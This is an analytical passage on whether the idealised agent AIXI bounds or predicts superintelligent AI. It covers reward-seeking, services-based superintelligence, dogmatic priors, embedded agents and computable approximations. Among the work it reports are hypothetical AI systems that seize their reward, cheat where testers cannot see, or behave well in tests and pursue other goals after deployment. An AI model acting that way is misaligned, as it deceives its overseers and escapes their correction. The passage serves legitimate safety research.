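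If resembling AIXI were the key to success, researchers who started from its equation should have had an advantage. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* describes a program that some researchers built this way, but the program never rivaled neural networks. AIXI may have influenced people more than designs. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and AIXI Labs notes that some would credit people who had thought hard about AIXI with key roles at leading AI companies. But DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search of possible moves, and its designers didn't derive it from AIXI.

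Defenders can reply that a theory may apply to a machine whose inventor never heard of it. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the limit on the efficiency of heat engines, but the limit already applied to Newcomen's engine. The limit on how far a predictor can beat the universal mixture M doesn't depend on how the predictor was developed either, so the history of AI is no evidence against that limit.

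The difference between real systems and the ideal does count against using AIXI to forecast behaviour. Engineers couldn't use Carnot's theory to predict which boilers would burst, because that depended on the metal and the rivets. How an AI system fails probably also depends on details of its design and training that AIXI doesn't share. AIXI Labs accepts that engineers usually achieve a capability before anyone can explain it. It calls language models the best-known approximation of AIXI and hopes to develop a theory of what they do. It also admits that Wyeth's earlier ideas about the limits of language models mostly failed to produce correct predictions. Those ideas may not have come from AIXI, but anyone who treats AIXI as evidence about real systems still has to show that it predicts how they behave.

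### Reward as a signal

The commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement also gave a reason to expect real systems to stay different from AIXI. AIXI takes its reward as given, but developers start with something they want, such as a working program, and use reward to convey it to the system. If the system learns to raise its reward without writing a working program, the reward no longer conveys what the developers want, so they change the training. They keep the methods that make systems respond to what they want. The commenter sees little reason to expect these methods to produce an agent that ignores it.

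The commenter doesn't dispute that the agents in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 argument would interfere with their reward. But the result is unsurprising, because those agents solve a problem in which reward never had to convey anything. The magic box in the paper's example already rates the world perfectly, so better judgement by the people who give the reward wouldn't help.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also considered an agent that tries to assist a person. The commenter objects that they combined a learner at the theoretical limit of ability with the crudest possible signal from the person. Humans know that everything they see reaches them through their eyes, yet they still learn what other people want.

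Companies currently train language models on a large body of text, then use reinforcement learning in short episodes with a reward that is fairly hard to tamper with. People can judge a short episode more easily than a year of work, and the earlier training on text may make it easier to predict how a model will apply what it learns. The commenter accepts that developers may move on to longer tasks, but expects this only if the reward still reflects what they want.

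Developers can correct only the failures they notice, which weakens this argument. Suppose a company trains 100 systems, of which 65 do what it wants, 30 cheat in ways that testers catch, and 5 cheat only where testers can't see. The company discards the 30 it caught. The share of good systems rises from 65% to 93%, but the share of hidden cheats also rises, from 5% to 7%, and the company now believes its reward is working. Cheating might be much harder to catch in a system that outperforms human experts at nearly everything.

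Wyeth replies instead that AIXI focuses on reward because reinforcement learning looked like a likely route to superintelligence when Hutter defined it. The mathematics also works for a broad class of other goals. Wyeth admits that choosing a goal that matches human values is roughly equivalent to the whole problem of making AI safe, so AIXI separates that problem from the rest without solving it. The wider choice of goals answers the complaint that AIXI is only about reward, but it makes AIXI less useful for forecasting, because if the agent's goal could be almost anything, we can't use the equation to predict what the agent will try to do.

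AIXI still has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but that score measures reward, so its maximum doesn't limit how helpful a system can be. A system that asks its user what they meant could be far more useful than AIXI while scoring lower. This objection doesn't affect the limit on prediction, which doesn't involve reward.

### What training by reward produces

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make rewarded actions more likely.

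For example, suppose a robot sees a piece of rubbish and either bins it or leaves it. The probability p that it bins the rubbish depends on a number θ in its network:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

When the robot bins the rubbish, a person gives it a reward r, and the training program changes θ by

α · r · (1 − p)

where α sets the size of the step. If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. With α and r both equal to 1, θ rises to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, so the robot is more likely to bin the next piece. The reward only determines how much the training program changes the network. The robot never has to observe the reward, and nothing in its network has to represent it.

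AIXI uses its model of the world to predict what an action would achieve before trying it, so it can decide to seize the reward button because it predicts a high reward. The robot's training strengthens only what the robot has done, though the effect may carry over to similar behaviour. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing its reward button in each episode, there is only about a 1% chance that it will press the button at all in 10,000 episodes.

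Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. By then, the robot may care about tidying up. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead, and so decide not to press it.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe an agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin in a video game. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, training rewarded running right exactly as much as seeking the coin, and the agent learned to run right. AIXI's equation wouldn't have predicted this mistake. The example is hardly reassuring, though, since the agent didn't learn what its developers intended either.

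Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and seize its reward, but he thinks this has no practical relevance to AI safety because, as far as he knows, training doesn't turn real systems into anything like AIXI. One objection is that developers keep the agents that collect the most reward, so they will end up with agents that try to collect it. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that have this as their goal. He also doubts the relevance of theorems showing that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. A typical theorem requires the agent to try every action in every situation again and again, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

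Turner's argument is weaker for agents that plan. A program that searches through possible futures for the one with the highest reward resembles AIXI much more closely than the tidying robot, and Turner expected the amount of search an agent does while running to matter. His argument is also weaker for agents that never stop learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate in an agent whose training ends before people use it, but happen together in humans and in agents that keep learning. AIXI Labs' claim that powerful agents converge towards AIXI is about agents that keep learning, so that claim and Turner's argument are partly about different machines.

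Turner has since found a mistake in his 2022 reasoning. He assumed that a network has learned nothing about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, including text about AI systems that seek it. It might reason about how to get a high score from the start, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that habit.

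He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he once did, but still doesn't expect standard training to produce it spontaneously. He has said that to prove him wrong, a system with ordinary training would have to choose reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself.

This demanding standard excludes most of what people call reward hacking. Language models often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program that should calculate them. Turner counts this as cheating at the task, which requires no interest in the reward signal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward code. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. But it was much less capable than the best current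 models, and it may not have predicted much gain from doing so.

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is pursuing reward or trying to finish the task, because both aims may produce the same actions. Højmark and colleagues try to separate the two by giving models contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If two copies of a model differ only in these beliefs and behave differently, the model is probably taking reward into account.

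Even if Turner is right, powerful systems might have goals closely related to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several possibilities, including an AI that wants developers to choose it for deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Such an AI might behave perfectly in every test and pursue something else once testing is over. It could be as dangerous as a reward-maximiser, but a forecast based on AIXI would be wrong about its goal and about when it was likely to misbehave.

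None of this changes an upper bound. An agent that doesn't care about reward still receives some, so it still has a Legg-Hutter score, and that score can't exceed AIXI's.

### Superintelligence as a collection of services

AIXI is a single agent that pursues one goal for its whole life. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that superintelligence might instead arrive as a collection of services that each perform a limited task. Drexler's exploratory engineering inspired Muehlhauser and Hibbard to study AIXI-like agents, but he thinks people assume advanced AI must be an agent because they use the human mind as a model.

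Drexler's main example is a superintelligent translator. It might know a great deal about psychology, history and engineering, because all of these help it understand a text. But its task ends with the translation, so acquiring money or protecting itself from being switched off would only waste resources. He thinks other services could be similarly limited, including designing new AI systems. AI could then improve rapidly without any single agent improving itself.

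Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce an agent like AIXI either. Drexler distinguishes the training system, which runs many copies of an agent and records the results, from the agent it produces. A copy might take an action that lowers its own reward because the result will help train later versions. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, researchers had to keep rescaling the scores so that each game provided a useful training signal, instead of simply adding them up as if they measured a single kind of value.

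A group of services also needn't act like one larger agent, even if each service is perfectly rational. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single measure of value could produce these choices, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

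Critics can reply that people want agents. Drexler himself gives the example of a reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid. One critic argues that services would meet the needs of the productive economy, but that someone who simply wants to be richer would pay a great deal for an agent that makes money by any available means. Drexler presents his model partly as a description of how companies develop AI and partly as a recommendation, which companies can ignore.

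A single language model can now translate, write software and plan a journey, although Drexler expected efficiency to keep systems specialised. His later summary, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies the framework to large language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Such a system might use the same general model for many separate tasks, but if the model also carries goals from one task to the next, the boundaries between services will offer much less protection.

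If the first superintelligence is a collection of services, it could have no overall reward to seize, and predictions based on a single reward-maximiser may fail. The limit on prediction still applies, because a single program can run all the services. If 1,000 services each need their own 1-megabyte training program, their combined lead over M could be up to 8 billion bits. If one 1-megabyte program creates them all, the limit is about 8 million bits, provided M receives the same data.

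Drexler gives a better reason to doubt that such a ceiling is useful. An ideal learning algorithm would make it possible to learn any given skill, but no system has enough time, information and computing power to learn every skill. We therefore can't infer from a limit on learning which skills the first superintelligence will have.

### Wyeth's reply to the critics

Wyeth once claimed to have rebutted nearly every criticism of AIXI, but later called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct, but too informal to show exactly where AIXI stops being a good model. Since even most critics accept that it is a good model in some settings, he wants researchers to find that point. Complexity theorists have often turned the obstacles they faced into theorems, and he hopes researchers can do the same for AIXI.

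For example, critics say that a machine based on AIXI might destroy its own computer because AIXI assumes that it stands outside the world. Wyeth replies that if the machine's limbs sometimes fail to carry out its choices, it can learn that events in the world affect its control over them. This may or may not be enough to make it protect itself, and a proof could show under what conditions it is. Researchers have also commonly assumed, without proof, that the simpler remedy of having the agent predict its own actions along with its observations would fail.

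Wyeth adds that standard training doesn't teach language models that they are part of the world either, yet many people expect agents based on those models to reach human-level intelligence. Humans believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and still discovered neuroscience.

This is a good reason to study AIXI's failures, but it doesn't make AIXI evidence about real systems. An informal criticism can also be right before anyone proves it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the universal prior might give too much weight to worlds where other civilisations manipulate its predictions. Wyeth first called the argument weak and complained that nobody had proved a theorem, but later decided it was plausible.

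The claim that powerful agents converge towards AIXI is no more formal than the criticisms of it. Until someone specifies which real systems AIXI is supposed to describe, critics can't prove that it fails to describe them. AIXI Labs says it won't encourage anyone to train language models to be more like AIXI, and would be more likely to argue against it. If developers took that advice, their systems might never converge on AIXI, even if the theory is sound.

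## Whether the ceiling depends on choices in the mathematics

Critics who doubt that AIXI resembles real systems mostly accept that no agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI. But which agent scores highest can depend on choices made in defining the score. One is the choice of reference machine, which determines how much each world counts towards the score. Another is the choice to treat the agent as standing outside its world.

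### Two doors

Kosoy's example of an irreversible choice works equally well with two doors that lock behind the agent. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the right door leads to no reward. In a second world, the rewards are swapped, and the agent can't tell which world it is in.

An agent that goes left with probability p can expect a fraction p of the maximum reward in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These fractions always add up to 1, so an agent can improve its result in one world only by making it worse in the other. More computing power doesn't remove this trade-off.

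If the first world takes 10 bits to describe and the second takes 12, AIXI goes left because that gives the best weighted average reward. But in the second world, AIXI then never gets any reward, while an agent that always goes right gets all of it.

A useful bias can come from luck, as it does here, or from knowledge. Hibbard says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would be a much better choice, although it would do worse than AIXI in worlds that have nothing to do with driving.

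AIXI would probably drive well too if it had the same maps and driving data as Google's engineers. The two doors are a harder case because nobody has been through them, so there are no data to give AIXI.

A bias can help a predictor too. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* points out that anyone can beat the universal mixture on one source of data by giving that source more weight, though they will probably predict other sources less well. But dominance limits how far ahead the biased predictor can get, whereas in the doors example a difference of two bits makes AIXI lose a lifetime of reward.

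### How to make AIXI do nothing

The weights depend on the reference machine, but this matters little for prediction because translating between any two machines adds only a fixed number of bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the programming languages LISP and Python as an example.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable protection. They found a way to choose a reference machine that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they like. The construction has four steps:

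1. Pick any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing.
2. Take an ordinary universal mixture of worlds, and define a new world that behaves exactly as the mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there.
3. Make a new mixture that gives this punishing world a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable world still has some weight, so this is also a universal mixture.
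4. Run AIXI with the new mixture.

Suppose ε is 0.01. AIXI then starts out 100 times as confident in the punishing world as in the ordinary mixture. While it does nothing, both predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing it sees can change those odds. If it acts, the punishing world gives zero reward. Even if the ordinary mixture predicted the maximum reward for acting, the expected reward would be only 1/101 of the maximum, or about 0.99%. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects inaction to yield more than 1% of the maximum.

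Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. The threat works only because AIXI never tests it. A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the result, criticised a cruder example in which hell gives a tiny reward for printing 0. AIXI would print 0, not receive the tiny reward and conclude that it wasn't in hell. The commenter's own version, which copies the ordinary rewards, could keep AIXI printing "I am stupid" for a very long time.

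A dogmatic prior can also hold AIXI to policies less extreme than doing nothing. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would do better. The game has no traps, so AIXI loses reward only because its prior makes it expect one.

Another of Leike and Hutter's machines makes AIXI indifferent between all its possible actions. Suppose AIXI has two buttons and runs for m cycles. Each program on this machine begins with m extra bits, which set the cycles in which the machine swaps the buttons. Every pattern of swaps has equal weight, so AIXI expects the same reward whichever button it presses. Its behaviour then depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule its designer gave it.

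The dogmatic machine can deprive an agent of nearly all the reward it could have earned, but it does much less damage to prediction. The new mixture contains the ordinary one with a weight of 0.005, so by dominance its total loss on any sequence exceeds the ordinary mixture's by at most log₂ 200, which is less than 8 bits.

### What this does to the Legg-Hutter score

For each reference machine, the version of AIXI that uses it still gets the highest possible score, but only because the agent and the test use the same weights.

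AIXI can score close to the minimum if the reference machine used to score it differs from the one it uses. Leike and Hutter take any version of AIXI, look at its first action, and construct a world where that action leads to zero reward forever and every other action leads to full reward forever. They then score AIXI with a reference machine that gives this world 99.9% of the weight. AIXI scores at most 0.001 on that machine, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also show that every computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

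Even a small difference between two reference machines can matter. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies predictors trained to imitate the universal prior, compares the weights that two machines give to the same hypothesis. If switching machines changes description lengths by up to c bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is more than a million for 10 bits. A high score on one machine therefore guarantees almost nothing about the score on the other.

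Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI bounds superintelligence from above. This bound differs for each reference machine. The first superintelligence can't outscore a version of AIXI when scores are weighted by that version's own machine, but it may score far higher when they are weighted by another. The theory doesn't identify which machine's weights suit our world.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, whatever the reference machine. An agent is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This standard seemed to avoid the problem because it doesn't involve an average.

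Leike and Hutter's proof shows that even a doorstop, an agent that always does nothing, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every computable world and better in some. Suppose there were such a rival. It would have to act differently from the doorstop at some point. Now consider a world that reproduces the events leading up to the first such point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that does nothing next and zero reward forever to any other agent. The doorstop beats the rival in that world, so no such rival exists. The world is always computable because its program only has to contain a finite history and one action. Since even a doorstop is Pareto optimal, AIXI's Pareto optimality is no evidence of how capable it is.

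### Whether evidence can correct a bad start

*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists in this field treat the choice of reference machine as largely insignificant, because the probabilities that two universal machines give to any sequence stay within a constant factor of each other. That constant matters less as evidence accumulates.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) tries to use evidence to choose the universal machine. His predictor starts with a weighted mixture of all universal machines and shifts weight towards those that predicted a training set well. He proves that its average excess error on the data falls to zero as the training set grows. But he also proves that a mixture of this kind is always equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some machine, so choosing the starting weights amounts to choosing a machine.

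Evidence can also help with irreversible choices if other people have already made them. Suppose AIXI's machine has a 20-bit bias towards the hypothesis that the right-hand door kills half of the people who use it, giving it about a million times the weight of the hypothesis that the door is safe. AIXI then watches a film of people going through safely. Each survivor halves the odds that the door is deadly, so they are about even after 20 survivors. After 30, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the door is safe, and AIXI has not had to use it.

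The film doesn't help against the dogmatic prior, because the punishing world makes the same predictions about the film as the ordinary mixture does. It differs only in what happens when this agent disobeys. AIXI could read every book ever written before its first action and still be 100 times as confident in the punishing world as in the ordinary mixture. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but it may never learn about the actions it doesn't take.

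They mention an exception for an agent that considers only worlds where it can always recover from a mistake and that looks further ahead as time passes. Such an agent eventually does as well as possible, whatever weights it first gave those worlds. So evidence can correct a bad prior when the agent can recover from mistakes it makes while testing its beliefs. A first superintelligence would have plenty of evidence about choices people have made before, but much less about actions that only a superintelligence could take, some of which could be irreversible.

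### Whether a natural machine would solve the problem

Nobody would choose a dogmatic machine by accident. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers should agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for people to settle on it without much discussion. Individuals could still write programs in any language and translate them with an interpreter. According to the paper, the specific choice of machine matters little as long as it keeps the constants in the theorems small.

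This is reasonable for prediction, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rank machines by how easily other machines simulate them. He imagined jumping at random between machines, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for the share of time spent on each machine in the long run. He found that no stable set of shares exists.

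Another idea is to accept only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that somebody would then have to choose the standard. The sizes of their translations also suggest that a length limit might exclude complicated dogmas but still admit the dogma of doing nothing. For an ε of 0.01, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes roughly the length of the standard machine's description, plus the lengths of the policy and of ε, and doing nothing is a very short policy.

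Even if everyone could recognise and reject a dogmatic machine, the two doors would remain a problem. A machine that isn't dogmatic can still favour the left door because its designers wrote "left" as 0 and "right" as 1, and one of these happened to need a slightly shorter program. A version of AIXI based on LISP might go left while one based on Python goes right. Both languages are natural choices, but one of the agents will choose the wrong door. Agreeing on a single language would make both agents choose the same door, but it could still be the wrong one.

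A real machine's architecture and training give it biases that may suit our world better or worse than AIXI's do.

More exploration can remove the dependence on the reference machine, but it is risky. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a variant of AIXI developed by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of exploration. In any computable world, its average shortfall from the best reward still available to it shrinks to zero over time, whichever reference machine it uses. But once BayesExp has locked itself behind the wrong door, the best reward still available is 0, so getting 0 counts as no shortfall. It also has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

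BoMAI, the boxed agent described earlier, can learn about traps more safely from its human mentor, who may know which door is dangerous without anyone having to open it. But BoMAI is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance. None of these repairs produces an agent that reliably picks the right door when nobody knows which one it is, and a superintelligence couldn't either.

### An agent that can't trust its memory

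AIXI's top score also depends on the assumption that the world can affect the agent only by sending it observations and rewards. A real computer's memory is part of the world, so a hardware fault or an intruder can change it. Orseau and Ring worked out some consequences for agents like AIXI in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012).

Normally, an agent gains nothing by acting at random. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.4, tossing a coin between them is worth 0.55 on average, so the agent does better by always taking the first. AIXI therefore never needs to randomise, and its standard definition is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same memory.

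Orseau and Ring describe a world that exploits this. An agent has two buttons. At the start, the world sets the agent's memory to a certain state, gives no reward, and records which button the agent presses next. From then on, pressing the other button gives a reward of 1. Pressing the recorded button again gives no reward and resets the agent's memory to the original state. A deterministic agent therefore has the same memory at every choice, so it presses the same button and receives 0 forever, while an agent that tosses a coin receives about ½ per cycle.

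In this world, an agent that chooses by coin flip outscores every deterministic agent, however much computing power the deterministic agent has. This doesn't contradict the theorem that AIXI has the highest score, because that theorem covers only worlds that don't alter the agent's memory. So the ceiling, as usually stated, doesn't bound machines whose memory the world can alter.

This particular failure is easy to repair. *Why Be Random?* reaches a similar conclusion about limited memory and argues that a random device helps even an agent that is ideal in every other way. A real AI system can generate random numbers with little computation, and a theorist can let the ideal agent do so too.

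False memories are harder to deal with. An agent can sometimes detect them by checking whether it would have taken the actions it remembers. But Orseau and Ring describe a world that repeatedly deletes the end of the agent's history and changes the last observation that remains. The agent would have taken every action in the edited history, so it can't detect the edits this way. They also argue, without a full proof, that even with a reliable clock, a reward-maximiser can acquire false memories without limit, because its behaviour eventually becomes predictable in some worlds. They expect a knowledge-seeking agent to be harder to fool, since nobody can keep predicting what it will do.

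An ideal agent that allows for false memories needs to know how likely its present memory is, given that it can't be sure what happened before or even what time it is. Orseau and Ring propose a formula that counts all the actions the agent might have taken and gives later times less weight. They suspect that no formula is uniquely right. If so, this version of the ideal depends on an arbitrary choice of formula as well as of reference machine.

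### An agent that predicts its own actions

A natural way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, analyses this variant, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, whereas ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the observations and rewards.

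Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in a very simple world. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and its reward is the number on the button it presses. A person would work this out in a few presses, and ordinary AIXI's mixture also learns it quickly. But they proved that for some infinite sequences of presses, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the button. Hypotheses in joint AIXI gain weight by predicting both the presses and the rewards, so a hypothesis that predicts the presses well can keep its weight even if it predicts the rewards badly.

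This is limited evidence of failure, because no computer could produce those sequences of presses and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI would choose its own presses and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable worlds.

They also found a partial fix, which bears on AIXI Labs' question about turning the universal prior's numbers into proper probabilities. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably doesn't extend to worlds that involve chance, but nobody has proved it either way.

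A world that contains a second agent like AIXI poses another difficulty. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and no computer can run AIXI, so the true world isn't among its hypotheses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fixed this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. When any definite answer would contradict itself, the device can answer at random. A version of AIXI with this device can consider worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but point out that such an agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear what we can learn from it about a machine that improves itself.

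### Playing against a copy

An agent that is part of the world may have copies in it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a theory of agents that predict themselves and one another. These agents consider whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. The theory changes which action counts as best.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other copy's will always defect, because defecting gets it more whatever the other copy does. Both copies reason this way, so each gets 1.

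An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will choose. Suppose it thinks the twin will make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting p + 5(1 − p), so the agent cooperates if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies that are confident enough of their similarity will both cooperate and get 3 each.

Meulemans and colleagues show that this sense of similarity follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe that runs the same program twice takes fewer bits to describe than one that runs two unrelated programs, so an agent with Solomonoff's prior starts out expecting others to resemble it to some degree. They add that real AI systems can resemble each other because many may be instances of the same base model.

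So the kind of agent that does best against copies of itself may not be the kind AIXI's equation describes. But the embedded agent isn't better everywhere, since it gets 0 if it mistakes a stranger for its twin and the stranger defects. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents whose hypotheses include the true universe come close to an equilibrium in which each responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs about similarity can be wrong. They also start from Solomonoff's prior, so the choice of reference machine could determine whether an agent begins above 71% and cooperates, or below it and defects.

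## Whether computable approximations keep the properties of the ideal

AIXI would be impossible to run even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. That doesn't affect the limit on prediction, but AIXI is evidence for floors and forecasts of behaviour only if an agent running on a finite computer can keep some of AIXI's special properties. Researchers have proved that weaker agents can keep some of its properties, but that no computable agent can have one of the most important.

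### Running every short program

In his 2003 paper on AIXI, Hutter also described a version for finite computers, called AIXItl. The t is a limit on how long a program may run in each cycle, and the l is a limit on its length in bits.

Hutter first considered applying these limits to the worlds the agent considers. The agent would average over worlds that a short, fast program can simulate, then plan by searching every possible future. It would match an agent that already knew the rules of its world and planned the same way, but would need about 2^l times as much computation. Hutter called the result practically useless, because an exhaustive search with a reasonable time limit plays chess very badly.

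AIXItl applies the limits to the agents instead. It runs every program of at most l bits and follows the most promising one. A program's true value is the reward it can expect, according to the universal prior, if it makes all the decisions from now on. No computer can calculate this, so each program has to output an estimate of its own value along with its chosen action. AIXItl would be easy to fool if it simply followed the program with the largest estimate, so it admits only programs that provably never overestimate. The algorithm works like this:

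1. Write out every string of P bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program takes more than t steps, stop it and set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
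5. Receive the next observation and reward, then go back to step 3.

Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. He means that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that program's in every cycle and after every possible history.

### The cost of 100 bits

AIXItl takes up to about t · 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100 bits, or about twelve characters of ordinary text, it has roughly 1.3 × 10^30 programs to run. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run one step of each, and it would have to start again for the next action.

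Checking the proofs takes about P² · 2^P steps, where P is the maximum proof length, though AIXItl only has to do it once. P is typically much larger than the maximum program length l, because a proof about a program has to describe the program. If P is 1,000, the check takes about 10^307 steps.

For a network with 10^13 bits of weights, 2^l has about 3 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. If l limits the length of the training program instead of the trained network, it falls to 8 million bits in the earlier example of a 1-megabyte program. But 2^l still has 2.4 million digits, and t must now allow enough time for training. Hutter mentions another algorithm that avoids the factor of 2^l, but it requires an even larger one-off computation.

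AIXItl is the closest this theory comes to a direct bound on real systems, but the bound is weak because AIXItl uses vastly more computation than the programs it matches. It therefore doesn't show how good an agent can be with a fixed amount of computation. It also doesn't show what those programs can do. Hutter points out that if some program of l bits outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, but somebody has to establish separately that such a program exists.

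### Programs that can't prove their worth

The theorem also covers far fewer programs than it seems to, because a program must come with a proof that it never overestimates its value under the universal prior. An ordinary neural network has no such proof. Its programmers could make it qualify by adding a line that always outputs an estimate of 0, which can't be too high if rewards are never negative. But the theorem would then guarantee only the trivial bound that AIXItl's estimate is at least 0.

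Even among programs with proofs, AIXItl picks the one with the highest proven estimate of its reward, which may not be the one that would earn the most. Suppose program A would earn a reward of 90 but can only be proven to earn at least 10, while program B would earn 30 and can be proven to earn at least 25. AIXItl follows B, which is consistent with the theorem even though A would have earned three times as much.

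AIXItl can also change programs in the middle of a plan. In chess, it might sacrifice its queen as part of program A's plan because A has the highest estimate in that cycle. If program B has the highest estimate in the next cycle, AIXItl follows B, whose plan may not make use of the sacrifice. Hutter acknowledges that it is hard to take over another player's chess game halfway through. He expects fewer problems when a task consists of loosely connected episodes, such as separate games, because AIXItl can then change programs between them.

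He doubts that sophisticated programs could make good decisions without anything resembling a justification, but he accepts that they may be unable to turn that justification into a provable estimate within a reasonable time. Chess grandmasters, for example, can usually explain their moves, but hardly any of those explanations would count as proofs. A first superintelligence could well have good reasons for its decisions but no proof of how much reward they will bring. AIXItl's theorem would then place no useful limit on it.

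More computation brings AIXItl's estimates closer to the best possible value. Hutter expects its behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow, but he doesn't prove it. If it does converge, it will have AIXI's faults too. AIXItl measures value with the universal prior, so a dogmatic reference machine could trap it as it traps AIXI.

### An answer with no sign that it is final

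A computer could instead keep refining its answer with no fixed limits on time or length. Leike and Hutter constructed a near-optimal version of AIXI that is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on a correct one.

A simple example is a program that guesses whether another program will ever stop. It runs the other program, answering "no" until that program stops and "yes" from then on. In every case, its answer is eventually right and stays right. But however long the answer has been "no", an observer can't tell from that alone whether it is final.

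On some reference machines, no general formula can give a sufficient waiting time. If a program could calculate one, another program could wait that long and read off the answer, so the problem would be computable in the ordinary sense. Leike and Hutter proved that it isn't computable on those machines, even for near-optimal versions of AIXI.

The difficulty comes from learning rather than planning. If an agent already knows which computable world it is in, and that world is certain to continue forever, a program can compute a near-optimal policy in finite time, though it may be extremely slow. This guarantee no longer holds when the agent has to consider every program that might describe its world.

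Other ideal agents have the same problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives limit-computable versions of two knowledge-seeking agents with finite horizons, and of an agent based on BayesExp, the variant of AIXI that adds bursts of exploration. These agents keep their guarantees only if they can compute for as long as necessary before each action. If a machine has to act by a fixed deadline, however distant, limit-computability doesn't restrict how bad its action might be.

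### Monte Carlo AIXI

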